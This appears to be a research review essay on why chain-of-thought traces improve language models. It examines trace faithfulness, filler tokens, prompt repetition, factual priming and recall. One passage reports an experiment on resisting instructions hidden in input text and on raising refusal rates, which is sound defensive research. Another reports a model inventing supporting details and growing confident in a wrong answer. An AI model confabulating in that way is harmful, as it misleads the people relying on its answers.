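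Wei and colleagues also varied the style of correct examples. Three people independently wrote sets of examples, and one of them wrote a second, terser set. LaMDA did much better with every set than it did without steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. This is evidence against any version of self-elicitation in which the improvement comes from one tone of voice. But all the sets contained worked solutions, so the experiment can't show whether the habits common to worked solutions draw out better answers.

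### Cutting, altering and rewording a trace

Experiments on the model's own trace came a year later. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences.

The first experiment cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In a question about TVs, for example, 24% was changed to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

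The table gives the change in accuracy with a trace and two scores, one for cutting the trace and one for inserting a mistake. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers altered the trace.

| Test | Gain from the trace, in points | Cutting | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
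| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The algebra results fit the decomposition explanation well, because the trace helped most on algebra and the answers depended on it most. Lanham and colleagues also found that models depended less on their traces when addition problems were easier, and that larger models often depended on them less than smaller ones did. Both findings make sense if a model relies on written values mainly when it can't get the answer without them.

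On LogiQA, though, the model relied on the trace a good deal, but its accuracy hardly improved. A model can depend on its trace for every answer without becoming more accurate, if the trace introduces errors as often as it corrects them.

The low scores on the science tests are also easy to misread because they are averages over all questions, including many that the model can answer without a trace. On ARC Easy it got 96% right without one, so most answers didn't depend on it. On TruthfulQA the trace raised accuracy by 4 points, a net gain of about 4 correct answers in 100. The model may have depended heavily on the trace for those answers, but that would barely change the average. It would be more informative to measure how a mistake in the trace affects the questions that the model answers correctly only with a trace.

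Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with groups of three dots, up to the length of the longest trace for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some. They also had a model reword the beginning of a trace without changing its values, then let the original model continue. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not depend on the exact words. This counts against the idea that a trace works like an adversarial string. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the manner of a trace matters, because the reworded trace is still an explanation.

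In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues describe how a trace might lead the model to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful writer, an idea close to self-elicitation. They did not test it, and they cited Wei and colleagues as having found evidence against it, though that evidence is rather weak.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

One way to separate the two explanations is to let a model break up a question but stop it from reading most of what it has written. Lanham's colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). They wanted traces that better reflect how a model reaches its answer, but their method can also be used to study why traces help.

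They call the method factored decomposition. Asked whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model goes through these steps:

1. It reads the question and writes a list of subquestions, such as what type of animal Scooby-Doo is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.
2. It answers each subquestion in a new context, which does not contain the original question or the other subquestions.
3. It gets the answers back and fills them into any subquestions that depend on them. Once it knows that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane, it can ask how big a Great Dane is. It repeats this until it has what it needs.
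4. It reads the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

This treatment preserves the pieces of the computation and their stored results. But when the model recalls the size of a pouch, its context contains no careful opening or earlier step that could influence its answer. If traces help by breaking up the computation, most of the gain should remain.

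Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary trace and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. The baseline prompt had solved examples but no reasoning steps. They tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 300 questions from each of four tests. Most questions in two of the tests, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, require combining several facts.

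| Test | No trace | Ordinary trace | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

An ordinary trace added 6.3 points on average, while answering subquestions in separate contexts added 2.1, a third as much. When the model answered the subquestions in one context, it did almost as well as with an ordinary trace, so most of the loss came from separating the contexts, which lowered scores by 3.8 points, rather than from writing subquestions.

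The results differed by test. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA, an ordinary trace added about 9.2 points, and separate contexts kept a little over half of that gain (5.0 points). On the other two tests, an ordinary trace added 3.5 points, but with separate contexts the model did slightly worse than with no trace. This roughly fits the idea that decomposition matters on questions that combine facts, while something else accounts for the gain on the rest. But with 300 questions per test, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the shares for individual tests are rough. Even the average gain of 2.1 points with separate contexts is not far outside what chance could produce.

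The lost two thirds can't all count as self-elicitation either, because separate contexts also remove information. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated it. At other times the answers supported more than one option. A model trained for the method might avoid these failures to split the problem properly.

The surviving third of the gain isn't purely from decomposition either. The question "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" may bring out a fact that the question about Scooby-Doo did not, simply because it is more direct. In that case the model has written itself a better prompt, even though it reads that prompt in a new context. The experiment shows that, for this model, most of the gain on ordinary questions depended on having the whole text together, but it doesn't measure how much of a trace's benefit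 comes from decomposition and how much from self-prompting.

Separating the contexts removed much of the influence of earlier text. When the user added a wrong suggestion to the question, accuracy fell by 29.1 points if the model answered its subquestions in one context and by 9.2 points if it answered them in separate contexts. The remaining drop is unsurprising, because the model still reads the suggestion when it writes the subquestions and when it picks an option.

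Radhakrishnan and colleagues also inserted mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues had done. A mistake changed the final answer on 9.6% of questions with an ordinary trace, 28.7% with subquestions in one context and 33.6% with separate contexts. The ordinary trace raised accuracy by only 6.3 points, so 9.6% is larger than it looks. The 28.7% is harder to explain by the model's need for the text, because the model was about as accurate with subquestions in one context as with an ordinary trace, yet a mistake changed its answer three times as often. It must often have taken a wrong fact from the text on questions that it could have answered without any text. A corrupted trace therefore tests whether a model uses the text, and may greatly overstate how much the model needs it.

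### Short instructions inside a trace

The opposite experiment is to add text that contains no partial result. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserted a sentence at the start of a reasoning model's trace and let the model continue. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, for example, the inserted sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

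The sentence raised the accuracy of four models by 3.0 to 6.7 points on IFEval, a test of 500 prompts with checkable instructions of this kind. R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, gained the most. Putting the same reminder in the user's prompt helped less, and using both worked best.

In a second test, the model had to carry out a main task on some text while ignoring an unrelated instruction hidden in that text. R1-Qwen-32B ignored the hidden instruction 34.8% of the time. Adding a reminder to the prompt raised this to 46.2%, inserting a sentence into the trace raised it to 50.2%, and doing both raised it to 66.4%. The model's performance on the main task hardly changed.

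The clearest case of self-elicitation involved harmful requests, which models trained on R1's output refused less than 20% of the time. Starting the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by up to 40 points. This sentence is the same for every request and contains no information about any of them, so it can't supply a step of a computation. It changes which of several available responses the model gives.

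The same kind of sentence also worked better at the start of a trace than in the middle or near the end. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* suggests that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect as it gets longer. It also reports that while writing a trace, the models gave most of their attention to the trace and little to the prompt, which would explain why a sentence works better in the trace than in the prompt.

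These experiments are good evidence that text in a trace can act as a prompt. They are much weaker evidence that this is why traces help models with mathematics, because following a format or refusing a request requires little computation, and the models could already do both. People also chose the inserted sentences or had another model write them, whereas a model writing an ordinary trace must write its own. A closer test would insert a general opening, such as "I will check each step", into the trace for a hard mathematical problem and then make the model answer immediately.

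### Filler in newer models

Filler helps some recent models that nobody trained to use it, although it seemed to do nothing for earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues noted in 2024 that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. In late 2025 and early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that several recent models do better with it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

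Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer, and gave five solved examples that also contained filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% to 72% | Not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% to 24.1% | 27.3% to 35.6% |
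| Letter in a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% to 61.0% | 18.4% to 36.4% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. With its usual trace switched off, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 also gained from filler, even when it wrote the filler itself.

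The theorems don't rule out the gain on equations, even though each step there depends on the one before. In the example, the model has to get from 51 to 102, then 81, 243 and finally 164. These four dependent steps can fit within the 60 or so layers of these models.

Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the models computed over the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts the internal values at a given layer and position into the token the model would favor if it stopped at that layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

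The models also used these values. In the task with one fact and a number, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal values at 100 dots from one question into another with the same number but a different fact. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the first question's answer. In the rest, that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th among the tokens the model favored.

Brauer and colleagues compared filler with a written trace on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, the intermediate numbers formed in order at the answer's position, from earlier to later layers. With dots as filler, they formed in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. With a written trace, each number formed just before the model wrote it. So filler seems to give the model more room for its usual single pass, whereas a trace lets it start again from a result it has written. This agrees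 with the theorems, though the researchers caution that they compared averages visually, on one task.

### Why filler does not help every model

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 recent models on two tasks, with their traces switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. One task was to evaluate an expression with five to seven nested operations, and the other was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

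| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8%, 99.9% | 98.5%, 100.0% |

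GPT-5.5 hardly needed a trace or filler for either task. Many experiments on traces have used four-digit multiplication as a problem that a model has to break up, so the same experiment can measure different things in weaker and stronger models.

The kind of filler also mattered. With Qwen3-235B, the fillers that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had five or ten. If the benefit came only from the number of extra positions, the choice of filler would not matter. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, colors or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short format and wrote long answers. The supposedly neutral text had elicited a different, unhelpful way of answering.

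One control makes it even less likely that extra computation is the whole explanation. The researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question or any other earlier text. Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler on multiplication without solved examples. Those positions could not have been used to work on the problem, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in where the model directs its attention. Brauer and colleagues saw no benefit from filler placed before the question. The results may differ because of the models and tasks, or because of where the filler was placed.

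Filler tokens can also improve small models' scores on ordinary tests. According to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding spaces, line breaks or punctuation raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions in MMLU and ARC by up to 12.4 points, with the largest gains mostly in smaller models. Adding many copies of a special padding token severely harmed most of these models. Since the effect depends so much on which token is added, some of the gains may come from getting the model to answer in the right format.

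Researchers can therefore no longer assume that irrelevant text has the same effect as no text. If they compare a trace only with a direct answer, they may credit the trace's content with a benefit that filler dots would also have produced. That benefit is probably modest for most problems. The study of 13 models reports that the gains from filler were small compared with those from an ordinary trace on the same problems.

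### Repeating the question

Repeating the question, like adding dots, gives the model no partial result, but the repeated text is relevant to the task. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the whole prompt twice and told them not to reason. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and got significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same total length did not help.

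That null result included DeepSeek V3, which did gain from dots in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Brauer and colleagues gave the model solved examples containing filler, while Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods.

Repeating the prompt probably helps because the model can use only earlier words when it processes each word. If a list of 50 names comes first and the request for the 25th name comes last, the model can't use the request when it processes the names. In the second copy, it can, because the request has already appeared in the first. On this task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question.

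Most of the benefit of repeating the question disappeared when the models were free to work step by step. Leviathan and colleagues found five significant improvements, one loss and 22 comparisons with no clear difference. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) similarly found that, across five tests of Qwen2.5-32B, repeating the question added an average of 3.09 points when the model had to answer directly and 0.67 points with default prompts.

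Leviathan and colleagues think this is because a trace often begins by restating the question anyway. If so, part of the benefit of a trace comes from reading the question a second time, which requires no intermediate results or change of style. A control that replaces the trace with dots would not reproduce this benefit.

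## Factual questions that have no steps to break down

Some factual questions have no steps to break down, such as what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. If a chain of thought helps a model answer this question, it is probably because the model is prompting itself and doing extra computation, not because it is breaking the question into steps.

Factual questions with no steps to break down are a better test of the two explanations than a whole exam, where a few calculations can account for most of the gain from chain-of-thought, as Sprague and colleagues found with MMLU.

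Prompts that make a model recall related material before answering are older than reasoning models. In generated-knowledge prompting, from 2021, a model writes a few relevant statements, which are then added to the question as input. In recitation prompting, from 2022, it recites a passage learned in training and uses it to answer. Both methods raised accuracy on some tests, but it was unclear why a model needed to write down information it had already stored.

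### Recall with the trace on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with the reasoning trace on and off. A model's stored facts are the same in both modes. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into fixed templates. They chose four EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers, such as who wrote a given book, so that lucky guesses would be rare.

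They sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. Larger values of k show whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Suppose a trace raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5% to 3%. Accuracy rises by only 2.5 percentage points, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts rises from about 39% to 95%.

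The trace raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k.

To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the whole curve into one number:

Ω = Σ k × (on_k − off_k) / off_k, divided by Σ k

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with the trace on and off, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100, so pass@100 counts a hundred times as much as pass@1. By this measure, weaker models gained more from a trace. The researchers suggest that these models have more stored facts they can't recall directly. But Ω measures relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 25% counts three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%. A weaker model would score higher than a stronger one even if the trace added the same number of points to both.

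SimpleQA-Verified also labels questions that require reasoning or several steps. If the trace helped by breaking questions up, these questions should have gained more than the simple ones. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that they did. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. But 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one fact, and the simple questions clearly gained, so breaking questions up can't explain most of the benefit.

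### Filler and recalled facts

The remaining experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed what the model read before it answered.

| Condition | Text the model reads besides the question |
|---|---|
| Trace off | None |
| Single phrase | "Let me think." once, in place of the trace |
| Repeated phrase | "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original trace |
| Facts, trace on | Facts from the model's own trace, in place of the trace |
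| Facts, trace off | The same facts, added to the prompt |
| Dummy facts, on or off | Filler about as long as the list of facts |
| Trace on | The model's own trace |

The repeated phrase raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. It also consistently did better than the single phrase, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

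On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, apart from small fluctuations, and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler helped as much as a real reasoning trace.

The question about Pennington comes from this study. The model answered 2019 with its trace off and 2018, the correct year, with it on, although in the trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but not with the single phrase. This example is an illustration but weak evidence, since two answers a year apart could differ by chance.

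Gekhman and colleagues suggest that extra tokens let a model exceed the depth limit of a single forward pass. The padding theorems show that filler tokens can't do this, but the model may use the extra positions to follow several associations in parallel.

Because filler did not match the real trace, the researchers next tested the trace's content. The traces rarely contained logical derivations. They mostly listed candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search. The researchers prepared the facts in three steps, using other Gemini calls:

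1. List every complete factual statement in the trace.
2. Remove statements that only repeat the question.
3. Remove statements that connect the question to the correct answer, or to the answer the model gave.

The remaining facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length, whether the trace was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the facts worked as well as the full trace and used far less text. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming and compare it to spreading activation, a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

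The third step can leave the answer in the list, as long as the statement that mentions it does not link it to the question. The model might then pick a likely name from the list. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer. With the trace off, this list helped less than the original one but still clearly more than filler. Seeing the answer therefore probably accounts for only part of the benefit.

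### How much of the gain comes from filler

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of a reasoning trace comes from recalled facts. Their accuracy figures seem to support the opposite conclusion, because accuracy with filler alone is close to accuracy with the full trace.

They report accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% with the full trace, but not on the same questions as the filler results. These figures come from an experiment on selecting traces, which used only 975 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 961 from EntityQuestions. It left out questions for which the model never wrote a trace with facts, or never wrote one whose facts were all correct. The accuracy on each full set of 1,000 questions must lie between what it would be if the model got every omitted question wrong and what it would be if it got them all right.

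| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full trace, selected questions | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Full trace, all questions, if every omitted answer was wrong | 27.2% | 54.7% |
| Full trace, all questions, if every omitted answer was right | 29.7% | 58.6% |
| Share of the gain that filler reproduces | 62% to 85% | At least 75% |

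At pass@1, filler reproduces well over half of the gain on both datasets. The omitted questions were probably harder than average, so the true shares would be toward the upper end. But not all of the gain from filler comes from extra computation, because the filler condition also switches the model into its reasoning mode.

The claim about facts instead rests on larger values of k, where results with filler leveled off below those with the full trace, and the facts recovered most of the difference. Both findings can be true, because extra computation may raise the probability of an answer that was already fairly likely, while related facts may bring out answers the model would otherwise almost never give. The shares also need not add up to 100%, since a list of facts provides extra tokens as well as content.

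The difference at large k may also come from variety in the contexts. If each of the 100 answers follows a list taken from a different trace, the model reads 100 different contexts, while the filler is always the same phrase. That variety should produce more varied answers, and so a better chance that one is right, even if the facts do little for a typical attempt. One could test this with lists of unrelated facts that vary as much.

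### Nine kings and the tenth

One example leaves it unclear how the facts help. A model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered Jitari Malla with its reasoning trace off. With the trace on, it listed ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that identified the tenth king and gave the model the other facts with the trace off, and it again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

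The researchers treat this as a classic case of factual priming, but it also resembles the shelf problem, because each king leads to the next and the model has to keep its place in the sequence. Once it has written that Mahendra was the ninth king, it only has to recall who succeeded him. "Mahendra, ninth" is a partial result, like 340 in 17 × 24. Without the list, the model needs either a direct link from "tenth king" to Birendra or a way to follow the whole succession within one pass.

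Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that small models store text in a way that makes it difficult to jump to a sentence in the middle. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to memorize Wikipedia passages, and it could recite a passage from the beginning almost perfectly. But when they asked for a sentence by its number, it got only 34.5% exactly right, and most of those were first sentences. When it recited the whole passage first and then picked out the sentence, it got 98.5% right. Qwen and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters had similar difficulty.

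The network was deep enough to recall a sentence directly. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on rearranged copies of each passage, so that every sentence came first once, it produced the requested sentence every time without reciting anything else. Repeating the passage in its original order did not help. From that order, the model had apparently learned each sentence mainly as a continuation of the one before it, and it may have learned the kings of Nepal in the same way.

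The list of kings therefore fits both explanations. It helps the model produce a name it has already stored, which is elicitation. But it does so by storing a position in a sequence that the next step needs, which is decomposition. Two changes to the list would show which matters more:

- Scrambling the order and removing the numbers should do little harm if the names merely remind the model of the right dynasty. It should do much more harm if the model follows the succession.
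- Leaving out one king from an unnumbered list in the right order should lead a model that counts the entries to answer Dipendra, who was the eleventh king. A model that the list merely reminds of the answer should still say Birendra.

However, ordered lists can't explain the main result, because the four templates from EntityQuestions ask for an author, a spouse, a music label or a manufacturer, and none of these requires counting. Priming worked so well on these questions that they are better evidence for self-elicitation than the example of the kings. Still, recalling some of these facts may take more than one step. If a model recalls which series a book belongs to and then who wrote the series, it is joining two relationships, as the models of Prystawski and colleagues did when they wrote out the intermediate variables.

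### The cost of false facts

False facts in a model's reasoning can also mislead it when it primes itself. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 traces for each question, using a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search for each fact. They reviewed 20 of the results by hand, and all were accurate. They then compared traces whose facts were all true with traces with at least one false fact.

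| Dataset | Correct answers after only true facts | Correct answers after at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap may come from differences between questions, since a model that knows little about a subject is more likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces with true facts and traces with false facts within each question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true facts and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference.

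Even this smaller gap may be overstated. With as few as ten traces of one kind, the measured accuracy for a question is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope would fall somewhat below 1 even if false facts had no effect. The average difference in accuracy within questions would be easier to interpret. A stronger test would be to change one true fact in a trace to a false one and check whether the answer changes.

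The audit identified traces that were more likely to lead to a correct answer. If the model had used only traces that contained facts, expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would have risen from 27.9% to 30.2%, and to 31.3% if all the facts also had to be correct. On EntityQuestions, the same filters would have raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. This has a practical drawback, because a system that can search the web to check each fact could usually search for the answer instead.

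### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Self-elicitation works only if the model already has the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which shares two authors with the study of factual priming, tests whether models have a fact stored. The researchers gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact. One passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops before his name. The researchers counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied "Bobby Paterson" with its reasoning trace turned off, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage.

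A fact counted as known only if the model, without seeing the passage, answered each of four questions correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two of the questions asked for the bassist and two for the band. The benchmark covers 2,150 facts, and the researchers sampled eight responses per question from 13 models.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts with the reasoning trace off, but only 11% or 12% with it on. The researchers considered three ways a trace might have helped.

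| Mechanism | What the trace does | Prediction | Result in reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response diversity | It makes the answers more varied | A correct answer appears more often among several attempts, but not more consistently | Answers also became more consistently correct |
| Inference | It derives the fact from other facts | Facts the model has not stored benefit too | The trace recovered less than 20% of these |
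| Easier recall | It helps the model reach a stored fact | Only stored facts benefit, and answers can become consistent | The trace recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts that the model did not know directly |

Suppose a model correctly names the club where Oasis played their first show in none of eight attempts without a reasoning trace, and in two of eight with one. If each attempt with a trace has a 25% chance of success, eight new attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one correct answer, but only about a 0.04% chance of including seven or more. Greater variety can therefore explain an occasional correct answer, but not a reliably correct one. In the Gemini and GPT-5 reasoning models, the trace made both occasional and reliable correct answers more common.

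The result was different for three Gemma 3 models, which wrote steps only because the prompt asked for them. They more often produced at least one correct answer, but less often answered correctly on nearly every attempt. Training a model to write traces may therefore matter for recall, although the Gemma models also differ from the reasoning models in size and training data.

Inference is harder to rule out. A model that hasn't stored a fact probably also lacks many of the related facts it would need to derive it, so inference would also produce a smaller gain on such facts. The researchers acknowledge this and favor easier recall partly because it is the simpler explanation for single facts.

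The test of storage is also some of the best evidence for self-elicitation, because it shows that the model can produce the fact without a trace if the context is good enough, which is close to the definition. But it shows this in only one direction, because the passage about Love and Money names the band. The test therefore can't show that the model could get from Bobby Paterson to the band.

The trace helped most with those reverse questions and with facts from less visited pages. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Models had no particular trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from four options, so they could recognize answers that they failed to produce. A trace may help by letting the model write its own options. The model can write "Oasis" as a candidate and then check whether Oasis played its first show at the right club, since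 it learned the fact in that direction. This would be a small case of decomposition, because the second step uses a name that the model wrote in the first.

### Why more thinking soon stops helping

A trace can't recover a fact that the weights don't contain in any form. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* states this as an inequality. If A is the true answer, R is the model's final response, M is the trained model and c is the question, then

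I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. However much the model writes, its response can't contain more information about the true answer than the model itself does. Suppose the question is a person's birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, and training taught the model nothing about it. The paper's bound then gives an error rate of at least 88%, and a blind guess would in fact be wrong 99.7% of the time.

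We can't infer from this limit how hard it is for a model to reach a fact it has stored, so the limit is consistent with large gains from the first few hundred tokens. But it does suggest that those gains will run out. Across 14 reasoning models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but the number of correct answers barely changed.

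Models sometimes guessed more when they thought for longer. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, spent longer on SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, it first said a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date.

### Training a model to recall

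Reasoning models learn to write traces mostly from mathematics and programming, so their traces may not suit recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested this on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, first comparing normal traces with empty ones. Normal traces raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, and from 25.9% to 80.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They helped recall a good deal, but much less than they helped mathematics.

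Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on the factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models. On MATH, it lowered accuracy slightly in three of the models but raised it by 1.2 points in GPT-5.2. The contrast is small and has an exception, but the added prompt should have made no difference if the models already wrote the best traces they could. The result therefore suggests that they had some room to improve their traces for recall.

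Ma and Hewitt next trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer and its format. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, but the 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Training on the model's own successful traces, without reinforcement learning, raised TriviaQA accuracy to only 63.8%.

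The traces became slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107 on TriviaQA, but they did not look like better reasoning. Before training, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on a writer called Abdul Hamid. After training, the whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt argue that the right trace for recall is whatever brings out the memory, whether or not a person can follow it. That is almost purely the self-elicitation account, but this example hardly supports it, because the trace contains only the answer and so nothing in it could have helped the model find Kipling.

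The training may instead have improved recall directly. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show that this is possible. They used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer immediately, and removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Across three models and several datasets, accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, a larger gain than step-by-step prompting gave without the training.

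A trace therefore makes up for poor direct recall, which training can also partly correct. Researchers could test whether training improved gpt-oss-20b's direct recall or its traces by giving the trained model an empty trace. If the model kept most of its ten-point gain on TriviaQA, training had made the facts easier to recall from the question alone. If it lost the gain, the model had learned to write traces that help it more, even if they look no better to a reader.

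## Which parts of a trace matter, and what happens inside the network

A trace of several thousand tokens can raise a model's accuracy even if most of its sentences contribute little. One sentence might supply the idea that solves a problem, while the next hundred carry out routine algebra. To find the sentences that matter, some researchers stop a model partway through its trace, let it continue many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Others measure what happens inside the network as the model writes.

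### The chance of success from each point

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, call this chance of success the potential. Let x be the question, a the correct answer, c the part of the trace written so far and y the answer the model eventually gives when it continues from there. Then

pot(c; x) = P(y = a | x, c)

A model can continue in far too many ways for anyone to compute this exactly, so Bachmann and colleagues sample N continuations and take the share that end correctly:

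estimate = (1/N) × Σ 1[yₙ = a]

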